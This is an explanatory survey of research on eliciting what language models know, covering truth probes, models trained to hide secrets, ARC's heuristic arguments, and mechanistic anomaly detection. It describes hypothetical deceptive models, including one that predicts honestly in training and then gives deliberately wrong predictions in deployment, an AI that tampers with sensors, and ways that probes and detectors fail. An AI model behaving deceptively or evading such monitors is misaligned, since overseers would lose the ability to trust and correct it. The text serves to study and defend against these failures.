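Narrow elicitation needs a probe that works on harder statements as well as on different subjects. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) held the subject fixed and increased the number of steps needed to decide whether a statement was true. The probes generalised significantly worse when statements required only a few more steps.

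According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe can fail because of its training data, even when another linear probe could still recover the truth from the same model. This happens when researchers fit the probe only to contexts in which the model follows its instructions, because such data can't distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribe. The ambiguity is the same as the one between the two reporters, except that instructions take the place of human opinion.

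It also matters which fact the researchers want. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on answers from personas that contradict the facts. All eight were linear and differed mainly in their training data. One was trained on whether simple statements were true, another on the model's response to being asked whether it had just lied, and a third on 129,776 honest and dishonest replies. Some of their developers called them deception probes, although their training had taught them to detect lies. A model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request says something false without deceiving anyone, so a good truth probe should react but a good deception probe should not. The paper reports failures in role-play and probes that had picked up spurious correlations.

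The broadest negative result comes from Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They built datasets around three difficulties they expect in realistic use, and tested unsupervised methods and methods that train on easy questions. They also tried averaging several methods and combining the two kinds. These approaches sometimes did better than the original methods, but none was reliable.

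### Models trained to hide a fact

In another group of experiments, researchers give a model a secret and test whether they can extract it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a particular word without ever saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word by questioning the model and by reading its activations. One of their tools, the logit lens, converts the activations of a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there.

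Five months later, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to act on a fact but deny knowing it. One model gave replies that fitted a female user, but claimed not to know the user's gender when asked. A second language model, acting as auditor, had to guess the secret using various techniques. The best technique in every setting was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which led it to reveal the secret. This technique did not use the model's activations.

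These results are encouraging about concealment in models like these, but they are weak evidence about knowledge that people lack, because the researchers had chosen the secrets and anyone could check a guess. The success of the simplest technique also suggests that the training had taught the models little more than to deny the fact when asked. A related method, *Split Personality Training* (2026), trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. This persona has direct access to the model's internal states, but the method still relies on it being honest about things nobody can check.

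### What a new architecture could break

These methods provide an average score on datasets whose answers the researchers know, but no worst-case guarantee. To expect similar scores on a future system, researchers must assume that the model stores what it knows in a form a simple probe can read, and that whatever separates true from false on easy questions also does so on hard ones. ARC's version of the problem did not allow either assumption.

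A new architecture could break the assumption that networks store facts as directions. Today's networks repeatedly take weighted sums of their activations, so a direction is a convenient way to store a fact that many later layers use. That reason should apply to any network that works similarly, though perhaps not to facts that the network uses only once. It would be much weaker for a system that spread its reasoning over thousands of steps, or that kept notes in an external memory using its own encoding. People would probably notice such a change, because the probe would start to fail on easy questions too.

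The second assumption can fail even if the architecture stays the same. The probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* performed worse when the questions needed a few more steps, and a more capable model will answer questions that need many more. A new architecture could add to the problem. If it spent extra computation on difficult questions, for instance, a probe at a fixed layer could read the activations before the model had reached an answer. People can score a probe only on questions they can answer, so they would not see this failure on the questions they can't answer, which matter most.

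Tampering detection partly replaces these assumptions with the assumption that failed tampering attempts leave evidence in the world. That assumption doesn't depend on how the AI works, but the detector has access to the world only through a predictor, so the predictor must also represent that the attempt could have failed. A more capable AI will also botch fewer attempts, leaving the detector fewer examples to learn from.

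## Heuristic arguments in place of proofs

Narrow elicitation drops the worst-case requirement so that researchers can test methods on today's models. ARC still wants claims that could hold for any network, but it now accepts less certainty. Instead of proving that a network behaves well, it wants to estimate how the network behaves by reasoning about its structure. ARC calls this reasoning a heuristic argument. Like a proof, it starts from the definition of the network, but further considerations can overturn its conclusion.

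### Why a proof is too much to ask

A proof has to rule out everything that could make its conclusion false. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, illustrate how demanding this is with fifteen balls on a frictionless pool table. The balls start at random positions in the left half, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and the problem is to find the probability that most of them are in the left half twenty seconds later. Calculating this exactly would require tracking 60 numbers, the position and velocity of every ball, and their joint distribution soon becomes too messy to write down. Treating the balls as independent reduces the problem to four numbers and gives a probability of almost exactly 50%.

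A proof that this answer is accurate would have to deal with every case in which the balls don't behave independently. In one simple case, all fifteen balls move almost straight up and down, so none crosses the middle. The same shortcut would also give completely wrong answers about a physical system in which life evolves, so a proof for a large system would have to show that life is rare in it.

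A large neural network has billions of weights whose interactions nobody designed, so a proof about it would face the same difficulty. Christiano, Neyman and Xu see no clear reason to expect formal proofs even for very simple properties of very small networks. Cryptography may also make some proofs infeasible to find. Suppose someone uses indistinguishability obfuscation to scramble a program that always outputs 1. Nobody can efficiently tell the result from a scrambled program that outputs 0 on a single secret input, so nobody can efficiently prove that the first program always outputs 1.

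Interpretability tries to understand in human terms what a network is doing. It demands less certainty than a proof, but it may fail if a network doesn't work in a way people can understand. A formal heuristic argument would not have to be conclusive, and a machine could check it, so it would not depend on human understanding. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also supported work by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others that uses interpretability to find compact proofs of a network's performance. In its 2024 *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC set out the problems it saw with such guarantees and proposed heuristic explanations as a way around them.

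### An estimator that works from arguments

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and gives no verdict on the statement unless the proof is valid. Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose a similar program, a heuristic estimator, which always gives a best guess. It takes a precisely defined quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, and outputs a number:

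$$\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n).$$

The estimator relies on people or other programs to supply its arguments, so its output is only as good as those arguments. It has to combine several of them because a single heuristic argument, unlike a proof, is not conclusive.

It also needs a default for whatever the arguments leave out. Christiano, Neyman and Xu use the presumption of independence. If no argument gives a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates:

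$$\mathbb{G}(XY \mid \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) = \mathbb{G}(X \mid \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)\;\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n).$$

Mathematicians already use this rule informally. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many of them. A number near 10,000 is prime with probability about 1 in 9. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1 in 85, so there should be about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The same reasoning applied to all numbers predicts infinitely many pairs.

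This estimate can be wrong by chance, since that stretch of numbers might contain no twin primes, or three pairs. It can also be wrong because the primality of $x$ and the primality of $x+2$ are related in a way nobody has pointed out. For example, if $x$ is an odd prime then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. For primes that differ by 1, the same reasoning also predicts infinitely many pairs, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. Until someone supplied that argument, the estimator would have given a probability of 100% to the false claim that there are infinitely many such pairs, because its probabilities account for chance but not for missing arguments.

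A network's calculations offer many chances for such mistakes. Christiano, Neyman and Xu work through a small logic circuit with three input bits, whose last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Presuming independence at every gate gives each earlier gate a 3/8 chance of outputting 1, and therefore gives the last gate a chance of

$$\tfrac{3}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8} + \tfrac{5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{3}{8} = \tfrac{30}{64} \approx 47\%.$$

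The true figure is 25%, because the two earlier gates share an input and usually agree. Given an argument based on this connection, the estimator should lower its estimate.

### Conditions that no known estimator meets

Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have. It should estimate a constant correctly, and its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. Its estimates should agree with what a proof establishes, and it should apply the presumption of independence. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments. The three knew of no estimator with all six.

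An estimator can produce impossible results when it has information about some relationships but not others. Suppose five quantities each have a variance of 1, and each has a covariance of 0.9 with the next. With no information about the other pairs, the estimator assumes their covariances are zero. If we add the five quantities with alternating signs, the estimated variance is $5 - 2 \times 4 \times 0.9 = -2.2$, but a variance can't be negative. A better guess is that correlation fades gradually with distance along the chain, which gives a variance of about 1. This fix works when the known covariances form a simple chain, but the researchers did not know how to extend it to every case. Their best general method, cumulant propagation, often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

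Even an ideal estimator would be vulnerable to selective arguments. Suppose it has to estimate the sum of three numbers, each either +1 or −1, and starts at 0. A valid proof that the first number is +1 moves its estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who wanted to mislead the estimator could look for such arguments. Having two opponents argue for high and low values doesn't always help, because in some problems one side's arguments move the estimate further than the other's. Christiano, Neyman and Xu believe that only badly behaved quantities cause serious trouble, and admit that the whole project would be in question if they are wrong. For alignment, the arguments about a possibly deceptive network should therefore come from a process that the network cannot influence.

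*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds a further condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. With no information about the digits, the estimate is 90, or 4.5 for each digit. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it is 78, the exact answer. Before the first proof, the estimator's estimate of its own next estimate should also be 90, because if it were 91, the current estimate should already be 91.

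They call this property iterated estimation. If $\Pi'$ is a set of arguments contained in a larger set $\Pi$, it requires

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

A related property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates don't help predict the error either. For example, if its estimates of $Y$ tended to be too low when its estimates of $X$ were high, it could improve its estimates of $Y$ by adding a multiple of its estimates of $X$.

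These properties are attractive but hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by treating questions about its own output as a special case, and researchers can't easily check what it would do with its own code before they have written it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried requiring that the estimator's errors average out over a known collection of problems and have no correlation with chosen predictors. For one mathematical test problem, they proved that computing a suitable linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. For the other, the estimator that met the requirement sometimes gave negative values for quantities that had to be positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed. The paper clarifies what a good estimator would do but doesn't provide one.

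### How a mechanistic estimate differs from sampling

The definition of a heuristic estimator allows random sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants what it calls a mechanistic estimate, a more restrictive kind that never assumes untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of a mechanistic estimate, but Mike Winer of ARC gave a worked example in 2026.

The task is to estimate what share of the numbers up to $2^{30}$ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$ has three prime factors, so it does not qualify. Let $\lambda(i)$ be +1 if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and let $S$ be the average of $\lambda(i)$ over all $2^{30}$ numbers. The share is then $(1+S)/2$.

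Suppose we work out $\lambda$ for a set $M$ of $m$ numbers chosen at random. The two estimates of $S$ are

$$S_{\text{sampling}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in M}\lambda(i), \qquad S_{\text{mechanistic}} = \frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{i \in M}\lambda(i).$$

The two estimates use the same numbers and differ only in the factor in front. The sampling estimate assumes that the unexamined numbers have the same average as the examined ones. The mechanistic estimate presumes that $\lambda$ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Learning one value therefore gives no information about the others, and changes the estimate only by that number's contribution to the total.

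If 520 of 1,000 sampled numbers have an even count, their signs sum to 40, so sampling estimates $S$ at 0.04 and the share of even counts at 52%. The mechanistic estimate puts $S$ at about 0.00000004 and the share at 50.000002%. If the signs behave like independent coin flips, the true $S$ is probably within a few hundred-thousandths of zero, and the mechanistic estimate is much closer than the sampling estimate. But that accuracy comes entirely from the presumptions. If every sampled number had an even count, sampling would put the share at 100%, while the mechanistic estimate would stay at almost exactly 50% until someone supplied a reason for the pattern.

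According to Winer, mathematicians have proved the first presumption, and the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved. ARC claims that if the second presumption is false, some heuristic argument would explain the failure, and someone could give that argument to the estimator as advice. ARC doesn't claim that anyone will prove the second presumption. Its later matching sampling principle is a conjecture about how well such estimators can perform.

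The factor in front matters for deceptive alignment, because sampling extrapolates a model's good behaviour in tests to every other input. A mechanistic estimate counts good behaviour only on the inputs examined. Any conclusion about the rest requires an argument about how the model works. The inputs or components to examine can still be chosen at random, because this requires no assumption about those left out.

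### Counting the surprise that an explanation removes

An explanation can be correct but useless. For example, someone could explain why a circuit outputs 1 for every input by checking each input, but this wouldn't show why every check gave the same result. Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggested judging an explanation by how surprising the fact remains given the explanation, plus how surprising the explanation itself is. The Alignment Research Center later developed this into a method it calls surprise accounting.

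The unit is the bit. An event with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, one with probability 1/4 carries two, and so on. For a fact $\varphi$ and an explanation $\pi$,

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{bits spent on } \pi \; + \; \log_2 \frac{1}{\mathbb{G}(\varphi \mid \pi)}.$$

Suppose a circuit with three input bits outputs 1 for all eight possible inputs, and its last gate outputs 1 when its two incoming signals differ. If we treat those signals as independent coin flips, the chance of getting eight 1s is 1 in 256, or 8 bits of surprise. Checking all eight cases removes the surprise about the result, but the explanation then contains eight steps that each had an even chance of going the other way, so the total surprise is still 8 bits.

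Suppose someone notices that the two signals come from gates that read the same pair of input bits and always give opposite outputs. With three possible pairs of input bits and, say, four kinds of gate, the chance that the second gate matches the first in this way is 1 in 12, so specifying the match takes about 3.6 bits. Given the match, the output has to be 1, so no surprise remains and the total falls from 8 bits to 3.6. With eight input bits, the unexplained surprise would be 256 bits, while specifying the same kind of match would take fewer than 7.

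ARC's example is also a circuit that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs, and its final explanation has a total surprise of 23 bits. The same explanation would probably also be the best for the weaker claim that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. Sampling can support the weaker claim, and the explanation then implies the stronger one. In principle, developers could start from what they learn from testing a model, look for the explanation with the lowest total surprise, and use it to predict behaviour that testing would miss.

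The figure of 3.6 bits for the circuit with three input bits assumes that all pairs and all four gates were equally likely. For a trained network, someone would have to assign a probability to each piece of structure. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had no general way to measure how surprising an explanation is, so they used its length as a crude substitute.

### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's approach depends on the no-coincidence principle, which comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. He proposed in 2023 that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, stresses that the reason need not be a proof. For example, Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4. Mathematicians later found a convincing heuristic explanation, although it relies on an unproved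 generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis.

Small coincidences need no explanation. There are about 1,000 statements that take 10 bits to write down, so one of them could easily be true by luck despite a heuristic probability of 1 in 1,000. If such a short statement were true despite a heuristic probability of 1 in a trillion, the coincidence would be outrageous, and under the principle some argument must raise that probability.

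The evidence for the principle comes mostly from mathematicians' experience. Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard. One awkward case is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns certain grids of +1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but a former ARC researcher reports that the team could not find a simple argument for it.

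The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit takes a string of bits and outputs one of the same length, with a different output for every input. Let $C$ be such a circuit on $3n$ bits, and let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

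It would be an extraordinary coincidence if $P(C)$ held for a random circuit. If $n = 5$, the circuit works on 15 bits, and 1,024 of its inputs end in five zeros. Each of their outputs has a 1 in 32 chance of also ending in five zeros, so we would expect about 32 such outputs. If we presume the outputs are independent, the chance of finding none is about 1 in 130 trillion, and it shrinks extremely fast as $n$ grows.

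The conjecture claims that there is a verification program $V$, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. It takes a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, and it meets two conditions:

- for every circuit $C$ with the property $P(C)$, there is some $\pi$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, for which $V(C, \pi) = 1$;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such $\pi$.

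The conjecture differs from a claim about proofs because the verifier may make mistakes on the remaining 1%. If the verifier never wrongly accepted a circuit, every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it. This would imply that NP equals coNP, which roughly means that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists believe this is false. A follow-up, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proves that under a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

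To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every candidate verifier either misses some circuits that have the property, whatever short advice it receives, or accepts more than 1% of random circuits. Finding one circuit that a verifier misses would not be enough, because a new verifier could have the answer for that circuit built in. If NP equaled coNP, the conjecture would be true, provided that random circuits almost never have the property. A refutation without unproved assumptions would therefore also prove that NP ≠ coNP, so it is unlikely soon. A more realistic refutation would start from a standard cryptographic assumption and show how to build circuits that have the property but hide all evidence of why they have it.

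The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason. ARC first tried a simpler version about counting triangles in networks of points, but learned little when it proved true. It would revise the circuit version if some clever use of sampling satisfied it. Even an interesting proof would leave a large gap, because the conjecture is only that good advice exists, not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. ARC therefore hopes to collect the advice while a network is training.

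### "Barack" is followed by "Obama"

A trained network is a mathematical object, and it performs far better on its training data than a random network would. By the no-coincidence principle, there should be a reason for this. David Matolcsi, who worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, argued after leaving that the principle doesn't apply so easily to trained networks. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of the 2008 election and the events that led to it, none of which are inside the network. An explanation of the network can only treat this pairing as a fact about the training data, which ARC calls an empirical regularity.

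If an explanation can include some facts without explaining them, there must be a limit on which ones. Otherwise it could include the fact that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, and the explanation would be worthless because a deceptive model would behave the same way. Matolcsi saw no clear way to set this limit.

Matolcsi raised a related objection, that a search for the best explanation might run out of computation before reaching the parts of the model that could hide deception. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. An explanation that used gravity would be simpler, so the search might rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never used. There is no limit to how much computation it could use on facts like this. ARC planned at the time to use a measure of explanation quality to decide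 what mattered most, but Matolcsi did not think anyone knew how to define one. He put the chance of the full programme succeeding at about zero, and reported that his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%.

An ARC researcher who discussed the objection with colleagues agreed that no realistic application to alignment could avoid empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

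### What ARC now says must be explained

Christiano, who announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC*, answered these objections in 2026 by changing the plan. ARC had previously expected to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as the chess rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano conceded that this was dangerous, since ARC might then accept the model's honesty without explanation too. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, one whose inputs come from a fully specified source. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much less often a chess program wins against a particular opponent after losing its queen, and its answer should be more accurate than one found by playing a set of games.

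He also changed the goal from explaining each question separately to finding one explanation of the whole network. For a network with a trillion parameters, this would be a string $\pi$ of about the same size, built up during training. A family of estimators $\mathbb{G}_m(X \mid \pi)$, where $m$ is the amount of computation available, would then use $\pi$ to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need some extra advice. Unimportant details would take up no space in $\pi$ and would require computation only when someone asked about them, so nobody would have to decide in advance which details to explain.

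Empirical regularities remain when the data come from the real world. Christiano proposes learning the simplest facts about the data that are enough to account for the network's performance, then explaining the rest from them. One simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack", which takes up a tiny part of the network. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not produce it. He admits that someone still has to decide which facts about the data to learn, and suggests learning roughly the ones the model has learned.

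This is a better answer to Matolcsi's objection about effort than to his objection about regularities. Under the earlier plan, ARC could have blamed almost any failure on an empirical regularity. It can no longer do that if it fails to explain a network trained on a fully specified task. But for networks trained on real data, the answer depends on the claim that good behaviour which conceals deception is always more complicated to describe than the facts worth accepting. Nobody has tested that claim, and Christiano says ARC can test it only once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

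ARC has not reached that point. It has estimators that work well on random networks, but trained networks are full of structure. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and turning it into advice. He considers good toy examples the next goal and says that continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign.

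## Mechanistic anomaly detection: flagging unusual reasons instead of translating beliefs

When ARC began to formalise heuristic arguments in 2022, it intended to use them for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which means flagging inputs on which a model's output arises for a different reason than usual.

### Comparing a new case with trusted ones

The Alignment Research Center proposed roughly this procedure for the vault:

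1. Collect situations in which the predicted footage shows the diamond and people are confident that nobody tampered with anything.
2. Find an explanation, in the form of a heuristic argument, of why the predictor keeps predicting a diamond on these inputs.
3. When the predictor predicts a diamond on a new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for it, and flag the input if it doesn't.

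ARC wants an explanation of how these weights, run on these inputs, produce a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it stays the same from frame to frame. "The predictor trained on real footage" is true but doesn't explain this. If the predictor's model of the world has persistent objects as basic elements, the explanation might be short. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation would involve light reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change.

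Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The footage looks the same, but the arrangement of atoms has changed, so the normal explanation no longer applies. The image is continuous only because the robber built the fake to match. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check. A diamond's atoms normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. If the diamond still appeared on camera for the normal reason, ARC would accept that the robber hadn't stolen it.

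Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a safe diamond, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, ARC wants to know how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on the trusted set. A strange input can pass this check if those mechanisms explain the difference, and an ordinary input can fail if they don't.

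A realistic explanation would contain many mechanisms, and one of them might be tampering that slipped into the trusted set. Suppose, to take the simplest case, that the explanation splits into four separate reasons:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| A locked door stops the thief | 9.6% |
| An alarm scares the thief away | 0.3% |
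| Somebody tampers with the cameras | 0.1% |

The owners can't tell which reasons are bad, but they believe bad ones account for at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases might therefore be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new input if it finds such a set that fails to explain the output.

With $\varepsilon = 0.2\%$, only the full list and the list without tampering are large enough. The list without tampering doesn't explain a case of tampering, so the detector flags that case and passes everything else. With $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$, the first two reasons are enough by themselves, so the detector also flags the harmless alarm. With $\varepsilon = 0.05\%$, only the full list is large enough, so tampering passes. The rule works only if $\varepsilon$ lies between the share of tampering and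 the share of the rarest legitimate reason. ARC's extreme example is a behaviour with a billion equally important causes, where each cause looks as suspicious as tampering that happens one time in a billion. ARC considered such false alarms manageable and was optimistic about extending the rule to explanations that don't split neatly into a list.

ARC hoped that the same procedure would catch deceptive alignment. Its example is a model that predicts videos but wants to maximise paperclips. In training, the model concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so its outputs vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to be honest stays fixed. In deployment, it gives deliberately wrong predictions to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, but in deployment the outputs vary because of the model's strategy. If the detector flags the change,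 the developers can shut the system down and retrain it on that input. ARC conceded that this may not be enough if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

### Easier to ask, but dependent on an explanation

The detector only has to determine whether two cases are the same or different. It doesn't need to express the predictor's beliefs in human concepts, so it matters less if the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms while the owners think in terms of diamonds. Nobody trains a reporter to reproduce human answers, so there is no human simulator to rule out. But a flag gives the owners much less information than an answer would. It means they shouldn't trust the footage in the usual way, but it doesn't show whether the diamond is gone.

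This makes the trusted set more important. In ELK, people had to label each case correctly, whereas here they have to be confident that almost none of the cases involve tampering. Because this assumption is about the data rather than the predictor's architecture, it could carry over to future systems.

The harder part of MAD is explaining the predictor's behaviour, whereas ELK's reporter could come from ordinary training on labelled examples. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining what counts as an explanation, finding sufficiently specific explanations, and checking whether a given output is due to one. ARC had some intuition for why the first and last tasks should be possible, but no simple story for why explanations could be found efficiently, and it called this the natural candidate for the main technical risk. According to the 2022 proposal,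 ARC's ideas for finding explanations broke down on examples where gradient descent also seemed unable to learn an honest reporter, even from perfect labels. If so, MAD may have inherited this difficulty from ELK rather than introduced it.

### Two reasons that may be impossible to tell apart

Even a good explanation would not be enough if no efficient program could tell which of two reasons applied to a given input. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this possibility with the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number $n$ is prime. The test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and passes $n$ if dividing $a^n$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of $a$. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail within a few tries, but some, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$.

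The smallest composite number that passes the test for every $a$ is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. A number $n$ without repeated prime factors passes for every $a$ exactly when $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each prime $p$ that divides $n$. If $n$ is prime, the only such $p$ is $n$ itself, so the condition holds trivially. For 561, it holds because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The test can therefore give the same result for two different reasons.

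Suppose we knew only the Fermat test and invented the idea of a prime to explain why some numbers pass it. Numbers that pass for every $a$ are nearly always prime, since there are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, the composites that also pass. But if we search for a number above 100 that passes for every $a$ and is divisible by 17, no prime qualifies, and the search returns 561. An AI that searches for plans with good predicted footage could similarly end up tampering, particularly when protecting the diamond is hard. Its predictor might contain nothing that distinguishes tampering from protecting the diamond, so in a sense the AI would not know it was tampering. ARC finds this extremely weird, but doesn't want to dismiss it just because "knowledge" is a vague word.

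Primes are not a true counterexample, because mathematicians have better tests. The Rabin–Miller test starts from the fact that if $n$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. It then keeps halving the exponent. Each new remainder is a square root of the previous one modulo $n$, and for a prime the only square roots of 1 are 1 and $-1$. For $n = 561$ and $a = 2$, both $2^{560}$ and $2^{280}$ leave 1, but $2^{140}$ leaves 67. Since $67^2 = 4489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$, 67 is another square root of 1, so 561 is not prime.

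Christiano knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody could efficiently tell apart. This did not reassure him much, partly because "distinct mechanisms" is hard to define, which makes it hard to search for counterexamples. He was also unsure how anyone would find a test that tells the mechanisms apart. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found stronger ones in the 1970s, and an automatic method for strengthening it would have to discover something about primes that they had missed. He guessed there was a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

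If no efficient program can detect tampering, MAD can't work, but neither can most alternatives. Gradient descent can't train an honest reporter if no efficient reporter exists, however good the labels are. Interpretability has the same problem, since understanding the predictor wouldn't yield an efficient test if none exists. Researchers would have to rely on some further property of tampering. They could secure the sensors until tampering was harder than doing the task, or argue that an AI could only defeat the sensors by deliberately trying to, which might itself be detectable. ARC disliked the first option for much the same reason it did not want to depend on extra cameras.

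### Safe distillation

ARC often worked on a simpler version of the problem, called safe distillation, in which it is clear what counts as an anomaly. Suppose developers have a trusted but very slow model $T$. They train a faster model $U$ on the same tasks, but worry that $U$ gives good answers only until it recognises that training is over. The goal is to build a detector that runs about as fast as $U$ and flags the inputs on which $U$'s answer differs from the one $T$ would give. This seems possible in principle because $U$ learned to solve the same problems, so something inside it should indicate what $T$ would answer.

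David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who criticised its plan for finding explanations, never understood how the detector was supposed to use $T$. The vague idea was to match parts of $U$ with parts of $T$ that play the same role. But suppose $U$ is a neural network that plays chess and $T$ is a program that examines every possible continuation to the end of the game. They may often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine which of the network's activations would correspond to which branch of the search. He was only slightly more hopeful about the case where $T$ is a language model that reasons at length and $U$ answers in a single step. Matching two models in this way also brings back something like the translation problem that MAD was supposed to avoid, with a trusted model in place of a person.

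### Detectors tried on quirky models

Researchers outside ARC have tested simpler detectors, which need no explanation of the model. Mallen and colleagues tried one on their quirky models, with "Alice" in the truthful prompts and "Bob" in the untruthful ones. As they describe in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, they ran a truth probe at every layer and collected the outputs for each prompt into a list of numbers $x$. They computed the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these lists over Alice's easy questions, and scored each new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance from them:

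$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

This distance accounts for how the numbers usually vary together. Suppose the probe outputs at two layers each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1 above average on a prompt, the distance is about 1.0. If one is 1 above average and the other 1 below, the distance is about 4.5, although neither number is unusual by itself.

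The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, although it had seen no examples of Bob. Both groups were harder than the questions it learned from, so it could not have done this just by flagging difficulty. However, Mallen and colleagues point out that a real user would have to choose a threshold, and that hard but truthful answers might make this difficult.

Even a good threshold produces many false alarms when anomalies are rare. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can catch about 88% of anomalies while flagging about 12% of normal inputs. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalous, it catches about 88 of them and raises more than 12,000 false alarms.

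Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that a detector could score well by reacting to any name other than Alice, because every trusted prompt contained that name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names with questions from the easiest quarter, and the test set used the other twelve of each kind with questions from the hardest quarter. With the extra names, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B did no better on any dataset except modular addition, and often did much worse.

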